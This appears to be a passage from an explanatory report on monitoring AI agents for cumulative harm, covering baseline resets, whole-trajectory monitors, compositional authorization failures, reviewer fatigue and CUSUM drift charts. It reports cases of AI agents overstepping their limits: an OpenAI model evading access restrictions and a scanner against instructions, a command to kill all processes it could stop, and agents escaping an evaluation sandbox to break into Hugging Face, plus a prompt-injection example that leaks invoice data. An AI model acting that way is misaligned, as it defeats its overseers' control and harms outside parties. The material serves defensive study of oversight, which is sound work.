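The scientists in Pauly's essay had lost sight of the old numbers, whereas NASA's engineers still had the numbers but their limit moved. Suppose the town's rule is to stop all draws at 75 units, to leave a margin above 70. One week the level falls to 74 and nothing bad happens. The evaluator concludes that 74 is fine, and later that 73 is, although neither week showed what happens at 70. This can happen even if the initial level of 100 is posted on the wall the whole time. To prevent it, an organization has to treat a looser limit like a new reference point, so that a safe outcome after a violation doesn't change the rule by itself.

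Both accounts are historical interpretations, and neither author could test whether better records or firmer limits would have changed the outcome. But they describe ordinary, competent people, so it is hard to believe that evaluators of AI plans would be immune.

### Conditions for a justified reset

The AI system that benefits from a larger allowance shouldn't decide on the reset, and the person who approves its plans every day probably shouldn't either, because that person wants the work to continue and has already judged each change acceptable. Someone who answers to the people downstream is a better choice. It also helps to settle in advance what would justify a reset, such as the end of a task or a new source of water. A request that arrives when the account stands at 11 out of 12 deserves more suspicion than one that arrives at 3.

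Whoever decides should compare the proposed reference point with both the original and the latest one, using the same measure, and should separate the differences by cause. Natural changes and changes that people have knowingly endorsed can become part of the new reference point. Side effects of the AI system's plans should keep counting toward the cumulative total until somebody has reviewed that total and accepted it. If things have improved, moving the reference point up to protect the gain needs much less scrutiny, since a mistake in that direction only makes approval stricter.

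Old measurements, confirmed failures and the reasons for each earlier reset should carry over, so that the next person can check the whole history. The harm threshold should carry over too, and the evaluator should recalculate the cap from it. The original cap of 12 units kept the reservoir above 70 for a task that ended by cycle 17. Suppose the town moves the reference point after cycle 5, when the AI system has drawn 10 units and 85 are left. Natural loss will take 12 more by cycle 17, leaving 73, so the system can make one more draw of 2, the same amount the old account would have allowed.

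If the town has meanwhile connected a river that makes up for the natural loss, the level will stay at 85 until the AI system draws water. The new cap can be 14 units, or seven more draws, because there is more water to share.

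## Reviewing whole sequences of actions by AI agents

A cumulative account covers only the quantities somebody thought to track. To notice anything else, an evaluator has to review the AI system's past actions and work out where they are leading. In 2026, OpenAI began automating this review for its own agents, and several groups of researchers studied what per-action approval misses.

Approving actions one at a time can fail in two ways. Sometimes actions *combine* into something forbidden. The AI system at the reservoir might get approval to copy customers' water bills into a spreadsheet and, a week later, to send that spreadsheet to a contractor, even though nobody would have agreed to send the contractor the bills. Amounts can also *accumulate*, as they did over the ten draws of 2 units. A running total wouldn't reveal the problem with the spreadsheet, because no quantity grew, and someone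 reading the log would miss the falling water level unless they also added up the draws.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods without help. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use, it did things that OpenAI hadn't found in its tests before deployment.

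In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions and, after about an hour, got past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already used the method in their entries.

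In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automated scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model worked around it. The model was open about this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Anyone who read the whole record would have seen what it was doing, but the scanner checked one action at a time. A better scanner might have caught this action, so the case is stronger evidence against OpenAI's scanner than against per-action checks in general.

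OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring access, it wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reads the whole *trajectory*, meaning everything the model has done so far in the session. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

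OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. The company gives no counts. It notes that the model wouldn't necessarily misbehave in the same way again, partly because of chance and partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the situations exactly. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

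OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. The monitor may not be the only reason, since OpenAI had also retrained the model.

A later test depended less on chance because it used a recording. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation's closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with an expanded version of its monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face in the recording. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the system, and a recording can't show how the agents would have reacted to an interruption.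 Better evidence came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later.

### A definition of the failure

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), accepted for the IEEE TPS 2026 conference, defines a *compositional authorization failure* as a run of an agent, or a set of runs, in which every action passes its own check but the actions together break a rule about what the user authorized. A run is everything the agent does on one task.

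The paper considers five kinds of rule:

- **Intent:** the agent stays within the user's task.
- **Provenance:** it doesn't pass on material from untrusted sources in ways the user has ruled out.
- **Consent:** it discloses no more than the user agreed to, in each action and in total.
- **Delegation:** it uses authority that someone has delegated to it only after a fresh check.
- **Purpose:** what it discloses depends only on information that its purpose entitles it to use.

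For the first four rules, one complete run contains the evidence of a violation. A monitor that records enough of the run can, for example, add up the disclosures and compare the total with the limit. The purpose rule is harder to check because it concerns what the agent *would* have disclosed if a fact had been different.

Suppose an assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, the same busy slot is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free both times, so neither offer looks wrong. But the user's free times are the same in both runs, so the different offers suggest that the choice depended on the confidential reason. For any two runs $a$ and $b$, the rule is:

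$$\text{task}(a)=\text{task}(b)\ \text{ and }\ \text{allowed}(a)=\text{allowed}(b)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{shared}(a)=\text{shared}(b)$$

Here "task" is the request, "allowed" is the information that the agent may use, and "shared" is what it discloses.

An evaluator who has only run $a$ can compare it only with itself, and any run compared with itself satisfies the rule. Flagging a run on its own is therefore always a false alarm, so a monitor that looks at single runs and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule, whatever model it uses. This is true even if the monitor reads the complete run instead of one action at a time.

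Tolerating a few false alarms doesn't help much either, because an agent that leaks the reason and one that doesn't can produce exactly the same run. A monitor could block nearly every disclosure once the agent has read the calendar, but that would make the assistant useless. The remaining options are to compare runs or to keep the reasons away from the part of the system that makes the offers. Because language models' outputs also vary by chance, comparing runs gives only a statistical answer.

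Like the inaction baseline, this comparison requires a course of events that didn't happen, but it is much easier to arrange because a company can run a scheduling assistant twice with different calendars.

### Nine language models as judges

Pandey and colleagues then tested whether language models detect this kind of violation. Nine models judged pairs of scheduling runs that broke the purpose rule. They first received the runs one action at a time and decided whether to block each action. In a separate test, they received both complete runs side by side. There were ten scenarios with three repetitions each, so every number in the table is out of 30.

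| Judge | Blocked a step in a leaking pair | Blocked a step in a harmless pair | Blocked an obvious violation | Flagged the leaking pair when shown both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max and Qwen3-30B (each) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |

All nine judges blocked the obvious violation every time, so leniency alone doesn't explain why they approved the leaking steps. They approved those steps because the evidence wasn't in them. Llama-4-Maverick's result of 17 also shows that a model can miss the violation even when given all the evidence.

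The experiment compares judging single actions with judging two complete runs side by side. No judge saw one complete run alone, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of review that OpenAI introduced. Pandey and colleagues report no results for judges who saw two complete harmless runs, so the false-alarm rate of the paired view is unknown. That rate could be substantial, because an assistant may choose a different slot for an innocent reason.

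The researchers ran into this problem when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling agent. Their first analysis reported a leak because the program had counted a word that happened to differ between the two conditions, even though the agent had offered the same slots in both. The corrected analysis found no leaks in 80 episodes, which puts the true rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Comparing runs thus needs a rule about which differences count, just as comparing a state with a baseline needs a deviation measure.

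### What a reviewer needs to see

Even when one run contains the evidence, someone still has to find it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a preprint by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), gives an example much like the water bills. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, and the file's name is unremarkable.

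Their monitor records what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own description. It also tracks where each file came from. A new file inherits the origins of everything the agent read to make it, so the invoice file carries a link to the raw rows. A file of totals would come from the same rows, so the monitor also has to consider how the agent made the file. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor gives one of three verdicts:

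- **Unknown**, if the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- **Violation**, if the record is complete and the action's effect would break the user's rule.
- **Allowed**, otherwise.

A monitor with only two verdicts would have to treat missing evidence as proof of safety or as proof of a violation.

The researchers separately tested how well people judge such requests. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four approval screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The third screen showed the event log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts but picked out the relevant earlier steps and stated their combined effect in one sentence. None of the screens showed the monitor's verdict.

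| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Harmless requests approved (of 120) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 | 110 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 52 | 108 | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's rule and the event log | 39 | 105 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 29 | 103 | 33.2 seconds |

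People who saw the history approved far fewer unsafe requests than people who saw only the short description. But the first two screens also left out the user's rule, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what the user had forbidden. Organizing the facts seems to reduce unsafe approvals further, but this is much less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

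The tests of the monitor better isolate the value of the history. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its memory of those steps. When it was used as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, the number of malicious runs in which an agent did something unauthorized fell from 52 of 120 to 6 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

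Both agents used small language models, with about 8 billion parameters, and could take at most 15 actions. The volunteers' scenarios had at most 12 steps. An agent that works for days produces a far longer record, and the unsafe step may come thousands of actions after the step that made it unsafe.

### Harm without an adversary

A monitor can look for signs of a planted instruction, as in the invoice example, or of a model knowingly working around a restriction, as in OpenAI's case. But an agent can also cause harm gradually without giving any such sign.

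*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) gives an example from mobile networks. A 5G operator can divide its network into *slices*, each with its own share of capacity, and reserve one for public safety. An AI agent that schedules traffic gradually lowers the priority of the public-safety slice. Every reallocation passes its check, but eventually the slice can no longer recover from a disruption within the required time. In a second example, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each with good reason, until together they break a rule about total observation time.

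The network declines in the same way as the reservoir, but slow recovery matters only when something has gone wrong, so nobody may notice the problem until the next emergency.

A monitor that looked for attempts to get around a boundary would have no reason to stop this agent, even if it read the whole record, because each reallocation would look like a reasonable response to demand for capacity. To find the problem, it would have to add up the reallocations and take the recovery rule into account. Lotfi and Karim say that some existing tools enforce rules about how a system's state may change over time. But people write those rules by hand, and the tools don't derive them from the policies and standards that govern the system. Their vision paper, accepted for the ACM AI Leadership Summit 2026, contains no experiment.

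In the closest experiment to this, a separate test, Pandey and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a small open model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked each action against the task's purpose only reduced this to 20. A guard that blocked further disclosures once the total passed the limit reduced it to 0, and blocked nothing in 120 control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

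The successful guard keeps a cumulative count of disclosures and caps it, like the budgets in some policy engines. It needed no special insight into the agent's intentions, but someone had to decide in advance to count disclosures and where to set the cap.

| Source | What it examines | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A real model's long tasks inside the company | Actions that combine |
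| Pandey and colleagues, nine judges | Short scheduling runs, judged by single action or in pairs | Actions that combine, visible only across two runs |
| Pandey and colleagues, live agents | Disclosures during one calendar task | Amounts that accumulate |
| Hossain and colleagues | Office tasks of up to 15 actions | Actions that combine |
| Lotfi and Karim | Examples from a mobile network and a hospital | Amounts that accumulate, with no experiment |

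None of these studies measures how the world slowly changes over many approvals. Even the disclosure test covers a single task, and every run started afresh. Testing for drift would require letting an agent's approved changes persist across hundreds of tasks and measuring the agent's surroundings at the start and end.

### Missing records

Reviewing a sequence of actions requires a complete record of it, which many agents don't produce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), another preprint, points out that the software that runs agents often doesn't record which effects have already reached the outside world. If an agent fails and an operator restores it from a saved state, its files are rolled back but the payments and messages it sent are not. The agent may then send the same payment again. A reviewer who reads the restored agent's history will see only one of the two payments,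 and a running total based on that history will be too low.

Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that sees only some of the events. It caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 when it saw all the events. Because the gate also blocked unknown cases, the agent completed 76.7% of harmless runs, down from 83.3%. They suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of which evidence is missing. That seems sensible when gaps are rare. If gaps are frequent, the person would get so many requests that the effort would be better spent on improving the records.

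Some actions never reach a reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an AI reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and the reviewer considers only requests to do something outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer never saw the 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox. Leaving these unreviewed is reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing that matters, but if people keep their working files there, an agent can change them bit by bit without asking for approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent could act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees, and they recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside the reviewer.

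### Long histories

Even a complete record may be too long for a language model to read at once, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text, its *context window*. When an agent nears that limit, it usually summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains that Codex's reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, which may not include a step from several hours ago.

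OpenAI's newer monitoring deals with long histories in layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes:

1. Simple classifiers scan the model's internal activity and pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of what seemed fine.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. If the reviewer finds something, an AI investigator reads the available transcripts across the agent's context windows and reconstructs the sequence of events.

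Internal use of Codex and the largest training runs skip the first layer. For these, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work, when details are most likely to get lost.

This arrangement saves effort because the investigator reads the full history only after something recent has looked suspicious. That works for a break-in, which usually includes at least one strange action. It may work badly for the public-safety slice, where the last reallocation looks just like the first, so nothing prompts the investigator to look back. Summaries could have a similar effect. If an agent's summary reports the current water level but leaves out the starting level, a reviewer who relies on it has in effect moved the reference point. A short table of running totals, passed unchanged from one context window to the next, would avoid this and take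 up very little space.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company seems to consider this worthwhile, since by November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

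OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. An agent can delete many files in that time, so this kind of monitoring can't replace a check before irreversible actions. The delay hardly matters for slow change, as long as the monitor detects the change.

### False alarms and interruptions

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, 107 of the monitor's 112 alerts were correct. But half of the test cases were violations, a far higher share than most organizations would see. Suppose only 1 in 100 checked actions is a violation and the monitor makes errors at the same rates as in the tests. Out of 10,000 actions, it would correctly flag about 89 and wrongly flag about 412, so fewer than one alert in five would be real. People who keep getting false alerts will probably start to dismiss the monitor's alerts.

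Each false alarm may also stop useful work. OpenAI made the first version of its trajectory monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. OpenAI says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but it hasn't published the number of false alarms before or after the change. Help Net Security reports that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A long task is more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm than a short one because the monitor has more chances to be wrong.

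Approving actions one at a time still causes interruptions, though. In Trębacz and colleagues' sample, 720 of the 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval under the old system. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

People also get worse at reviewing actions as the number of requests grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session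 length. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. The figures show that people tire of frequent approval, but because they concern single dangerous commands, they don't show that an automatic reviewer would notice drift.

It may be better to ask people for approval less often and about larger units of work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of single requests. People could be reading plans more carefully, or they could often want a different approach for reasons unrelated to safety. Nobody has shown that they catch more harm by reviewing plans. An agent may also depart from an approved plan, so a reviewer who makes only a few decisions per task would need to see running totals of what the agent has actually changed, along with its next plan.

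## Detecting slow drift in noisy measurements

Running totals are only as accurate as the measurements they add up. Suppose each plan at the reservoir forecasts a draw of 2 units but takes 3, because 1 unit leaks out of a pipe before it reaches the pump's meter. With the natural loss of 1 unit, the level should fall by an average of 3 units per cycle but falls by 4. Rain and evaporation vary, so the measured fall has a standard deviation (SD) of 2 units. A single fall of 4 units is poor evidence of a leak, since about three cycles in ten would show a fall of 4 or more even without a leak.

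Factory engineers have the same problem with machines that wear out slowly, and they use control charts to deal with it.

### Single readings and running sums

A *Shewhart chart* raises an alarm when one reading is more than 3 SDs from its expected value. At the reservoir, that means a fall of more than 9 units in one cycle or a rise of more than 3. With the leak, only about 1 reading in 155 is outside those limits. Because the chart tests each reading separately, it does not detect that most readings are slightly too high.

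A *cumulative sum chart*, or *CUSUM chart*, adds up departures from a fixed target. Let $x_i$ be the fall in cycle $i$, $\mu_0$ the target (3 units) and $\sigma$ the SD (2 units). The departure in SDs is $y_i = (x_i - \mu_0)/\sigma$, and the sum is:

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

The chart gives an alarm when $C_i$ exceeds $h$. This version detects falls that are too large, and a mirror-image sum can detect falls that are too small.

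The first setting, $k$, is an allowance for noise. Without it, the sum would wander further from zero even if nothing was wrong. The reset to zero prevents a wet month from building up a credit that could hide a later leak. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best $k$ is half the shift the user wants to detect. With that $k$, no other chart with the same rate of false alarms detects the shift sooner on average. The second setting, $h$, is the amount of evidence needed to trigger an alarm.

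The leak is a shift of 0.5 SDs, so the best allowance $k$ is 0.25 SDs, or 0.5 units of water. Suppose the level falls by 5, 2, 6, 4, 1 and 7 units in six cycles. If we subtract the target and the allowance from each reading and add up the results, the running sum is 1.5, 0, 2.5, 3, 0.5 and 4 units. None of these readings would trigger the Shewhart chart, but the sum has begun to rise.

### How long the charts take

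Statisticians compare charts by their *average run length*, the average number of readings up to an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a real shift. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these values for charts that detect shifts in both directions:

| Real shift | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart ($k = 0.5$, $h = 5$) | The same CUSUM chart with a head start |
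|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 SDs | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 SDs | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM chart detects the two small shifts about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects a shift of 3 SDs slightly faster than the ordinary CUSUM chart, so engineers often use both. With the head start, the sum begins at $h/2$ instead of 0, which is useful just after a repair that may not have worked.

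Both charts are too slow for the original reservoir because, with the leak, the level passes 70 in cycle 8, long before either chart raises an alarm on average. A reservoir this small has to be protected by the cap on the total measured effect and the rule that stops all draws near 70.

The charts are more useful when there is time to collect evidence. With the same plans, leak and weather, a reservoir that starts with 1,000 units falls to 700, the level at which serious harm occurs, after about 75 cycles instead of 100. The CUSUM chart gives an alarm after 38 cycles on average, when about 848 units are left. The Shewhart chart has a 38% chance of giving an alarm before the level reaches 700.

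An alarm also roughly indicates when the shift began. Bourazas's rule dates the shift to just after the sum was last at zero. In the textbook chapter's example, the average of simulated readings rises from the eighth reading on, and the CUSUM chart gives an alarm at the twelfth. But the sum was last at zero at the first reading, so the rule dates the shift to the second, six readings too early. Someone looking for the plan responsible should therefore also check well after the estimated date.

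### Where the target and the noise come from

To set up either chart, an evaluator has to know how the readings behave when nothing is wrong. The statistician Donald Wheeler (2022) objects to CUSUM charts for this reason, arguing that they assume a process already runs predictably, when its operators first need to find out whether it does. A town may have years of water levels from before the AI system arrived, but a company that gives an AI agent a new kind of task has no such history.

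The published run lengths also assume that each reading is independent of the last. The reservoir's readings probably aren't, because dry weeks tend to follow dry weeks. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring readings cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. A correlation of −0.5 lengthens it to 743 but also makes the chart slower to react. A faulty water gauge can cause negative correlation, because a level that reads too low in one cycle makes the next fall look too small.

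The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and chart the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but weakens the signal. If consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.5, the prediction already includes half of any lasting excess, so a leak of 1 unit adds only 0.5 units to each error after the first.

### A target that follows the data

A fixed target eventually goes out of date, which is a reason to keep re-estimating it from recent readings. The international standard for CUSUM charts, ISO (2021), lists a given target and a performance-based target as separate options. People who monitor data for drift similarly choose between a *fixed reference window*, which always contains the same early readings, and a *sliding reference window*, which contains the latest ones.

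Suppose the target at the larger reservoir is the average fall over the previous 20 cycles. As the leak continues, it affects more of those 20 cycles. The table leaves out random variation and shows the CUSUM in units of water, with an allowance of 0.5.

| Cycles since the leak began | Sliding target | Sum with the fixed target of 3 | Sum with the sliding target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
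| 10 | 3.45 | 5 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 3.95 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 20 | 0 |

With the fixed target, the sum keeps growing until it causes an alarm, but with the sliding target it peaks at 2.75 units and returns to zero, even though the reservoir is still losing an extra unit every cycle. If the sliding-target chart gives no alarm in the first few cycles, it probably won't give a real one later. Sliding the target has the same effect as resetting the baseline every cycle without review.

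A leak that grows slowly is even easier to miss. If each plan takes 0.04 units more than the one before, then after 50 cycles a plan takes 4 units instead of 2. But the sliding target lags 10.5 cycles behind on average, so each reading is only 0.42 units above it. This gap is smaller than the allowance and stays the same however large the draws become.

A sliding window works for sudden changes, such as a burst pipe, and avoids repeated alarms caused by summer being drier than spring. For slow drift, a fixed reference is better, with each reading corrected for measured rain and temperature.

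### How quickly an evaluation goes out of date

The AI system's own behavior can also drift. Evaluators usually measure this by scoring samples of its work. In the preliminary working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) study an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches, about two weeks apart, between March and August 2026.

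The first difficulty was that one reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 SDs lower than another. When the stricter reviewer joined in May, the agent's improvement disappeared from the average scores. The raw trend was 0.002 SDs per month, compared with 0.102 after the researchers corrected for who did the scoring. A more lenient reviewer or a new version of an AI reviewer could hide a decline in the same way. The researchers could make the correction only because both reviewers had scored parts of the same batches.

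They then estimated how fast the agent's real quality moved. Their model treats the movement as random steps with variance $q$ per week. If the latest estimate has variance $P$, the uncertainty after $s$ weeks is $P + qs$. The evaluation is out of date when this reaches $D^2$, where $D$ is the size of a change that matters:

$$s = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

For $D$, Zhang and Esposito used 0.20 SDs, the largest change they saw around a software release. In a typical week, quality moved by about 0.086 SDs for reasons not found in the company's release log, so $q$ is about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply that $P$ is about 0.003. Together, these values give 5 weeks.

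The 95% interval for the drift rate gives a range of 1 to 21 weeks, so this is only a starting point for a schedule. The model also fits imperfectly. Most of the unexplained movement came from one jump in late May, and the other changes between releases were consistent with no drift. The jump is still a good reason to evaluate on a schedule, since a company that checked its agent only after its own releases could have missed it.

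The paper also gives a formula for the cheapest interval between evaluations. It holds when sampling noise is small compared with the drift between evaluations:

$$s^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an evaluation and $\kappa$ is the cost of being uncertain. If $q$ is four times as large, evaluations should be twice as frequent. Zhang and Esposito didn't know $c$ or $\kappa$ for this company, so they didn't calculate the best interval between evaluations.

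Both formulas assume that quality is as likely to go up as down. Steady drift in one direction adds up faster than random steps, so an evaluator who expects it should instead calculate how much quality could be lost before the next review.

### A threshold that almost everything exceeds

*Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a monitor for AI agents at financial institutions. It converts each agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reference is the average vector from a set of runs that the institution has certified, with people checking at least 10% of them. The monitor measures the angle between the reference and the average vector of the latest 100 runs. Because the reference is fixed, slow drift can't enter it, but a fixed reference is of little use if the alarm threshold is wrong.

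Even an unchanged agent will show some difference between the two averages, because both come from limited samples. For the riskiest agents, the reference has 500 runs. One common way to set the threshold is to repeatedly split those runs in half, measure the difference between the halves each time, and choose a value that only 5% of the differences exceed. In the researchers' simulation, this threshold flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time.

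The threshold is too low because the sample sizes differ. The random variation depends on $\frac{1}{250} + \frac{1}{250} = 0.008$ for the two halves but on $\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{100} = 0.012$ for the real comparison, so the halves understate it by a third. This has a large effect because the vectors have 128 numbers, and a measure that combines so many small differences varies little between readings of an unchanged agent, so a threshold that is somewhat too low falls below almost all of them.

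The solution is to set the threshold using samples of 500 and 100 drawn from the certified runs, the same sizes as in the real comparison. With this threshold, the monitor in the simulation flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten unchanged ones. However, the vectors were artificial and the alterations were large, between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold. The result shows that calibration matters, but it doesn't show that the monitor would detect slow drift in a real agent.

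A threshold correctly set to a 5% false-alarm rate can still cause too many alarms. An institution with 20 unchanged agents would get about one false alarm per round of checks. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore have a person review any reading between the threshold and 1.5 times the threshold, and take an agent out of service only if the reading is higher or the problem persists.

### Choosing the threshold and the review interval

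For the leak, an evaluator can calculate in advance what each threshold would cost. Bourazas gives an approximate formula for the average run length, with $b = h + 1.166$:

$$\text{run length} \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}$$

This gives the time between false alarms, and replacing $k$ with $k - \delta$ gives the detection time for a shift of $\delta$ SDs. The table uses his thresholds for $k = 0.25$ and covers only falls that are too large.

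| Average cycles between false alarms | Alarm when the sum exceeds | Average cycles to detect the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.7 units | 11 |
| 100 | 8.8 units | 15 |
| 370 | 13.4 units | 24 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 units | 31 |

Making false alarms twenty times rarer makes detection only about three times slower. The leak loses 1 unit per cycle, so the last column is also the average amount of water lost before the alarm. If the town can tolerate losing only 12 units, it has to accept a false alarm about every 50 cycles or reduce the noise.

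Reducing the noise helps far more than adjusting the threshold. If the evaluator could use a rain gauge to halve the SD to 1 unit, the leak would be a shift of one SD. A chart with a false alarm every 370 cycles would then detect it in about 9 cycles instead of 24.

Using more charts also produces more false alarms. Fifty charts that each give a false alarm every 370 cycles would together give one about every 7 cycles. Reducing the combined rate to one every 370 cycles would raise the detection time for the leak to about 54 cycles.

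Reading the reservoir level more often does little to speed up the detection of slow drift. If someone read the level every five cycles, the average detection time would still be about 24 cycles, because the level reflects everything that happened between readings. Frequent readings are necessary for catching sudden changes. They also matter when nothing keeps a record between reviews, as with an AI agent whose mistakes leave no trace.

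The allowance $k$ is itself a small per-step tolerance, so a CUSUM chart can't replace the cumulative account. If each plan took only 0.4 units too much, a chart with a threshold of 13.4 would need about 82 cycles to raise an alarm, and by then the reservoir would have lost 33 extra units.

### Changes that nobody measures

A chart can't detect a change in something nobody measures. Zhang and Esposito found an example in a test version of the interviewing agent. Reviewers scored it on a technical checklist with nine categories and also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10. Within about two months, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9, while the checklist scores barely changed. The checklist didn't cover whatever was wrong, so the decline is visible only because reviewers also gave an overall rating.

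The reservoir's water could become too salty to drink while its level followed the forecast exactly. Someone who regularly talked to the people downstream might hear about this and begin measuring salinity too, but they would have no starting value to compare it with.
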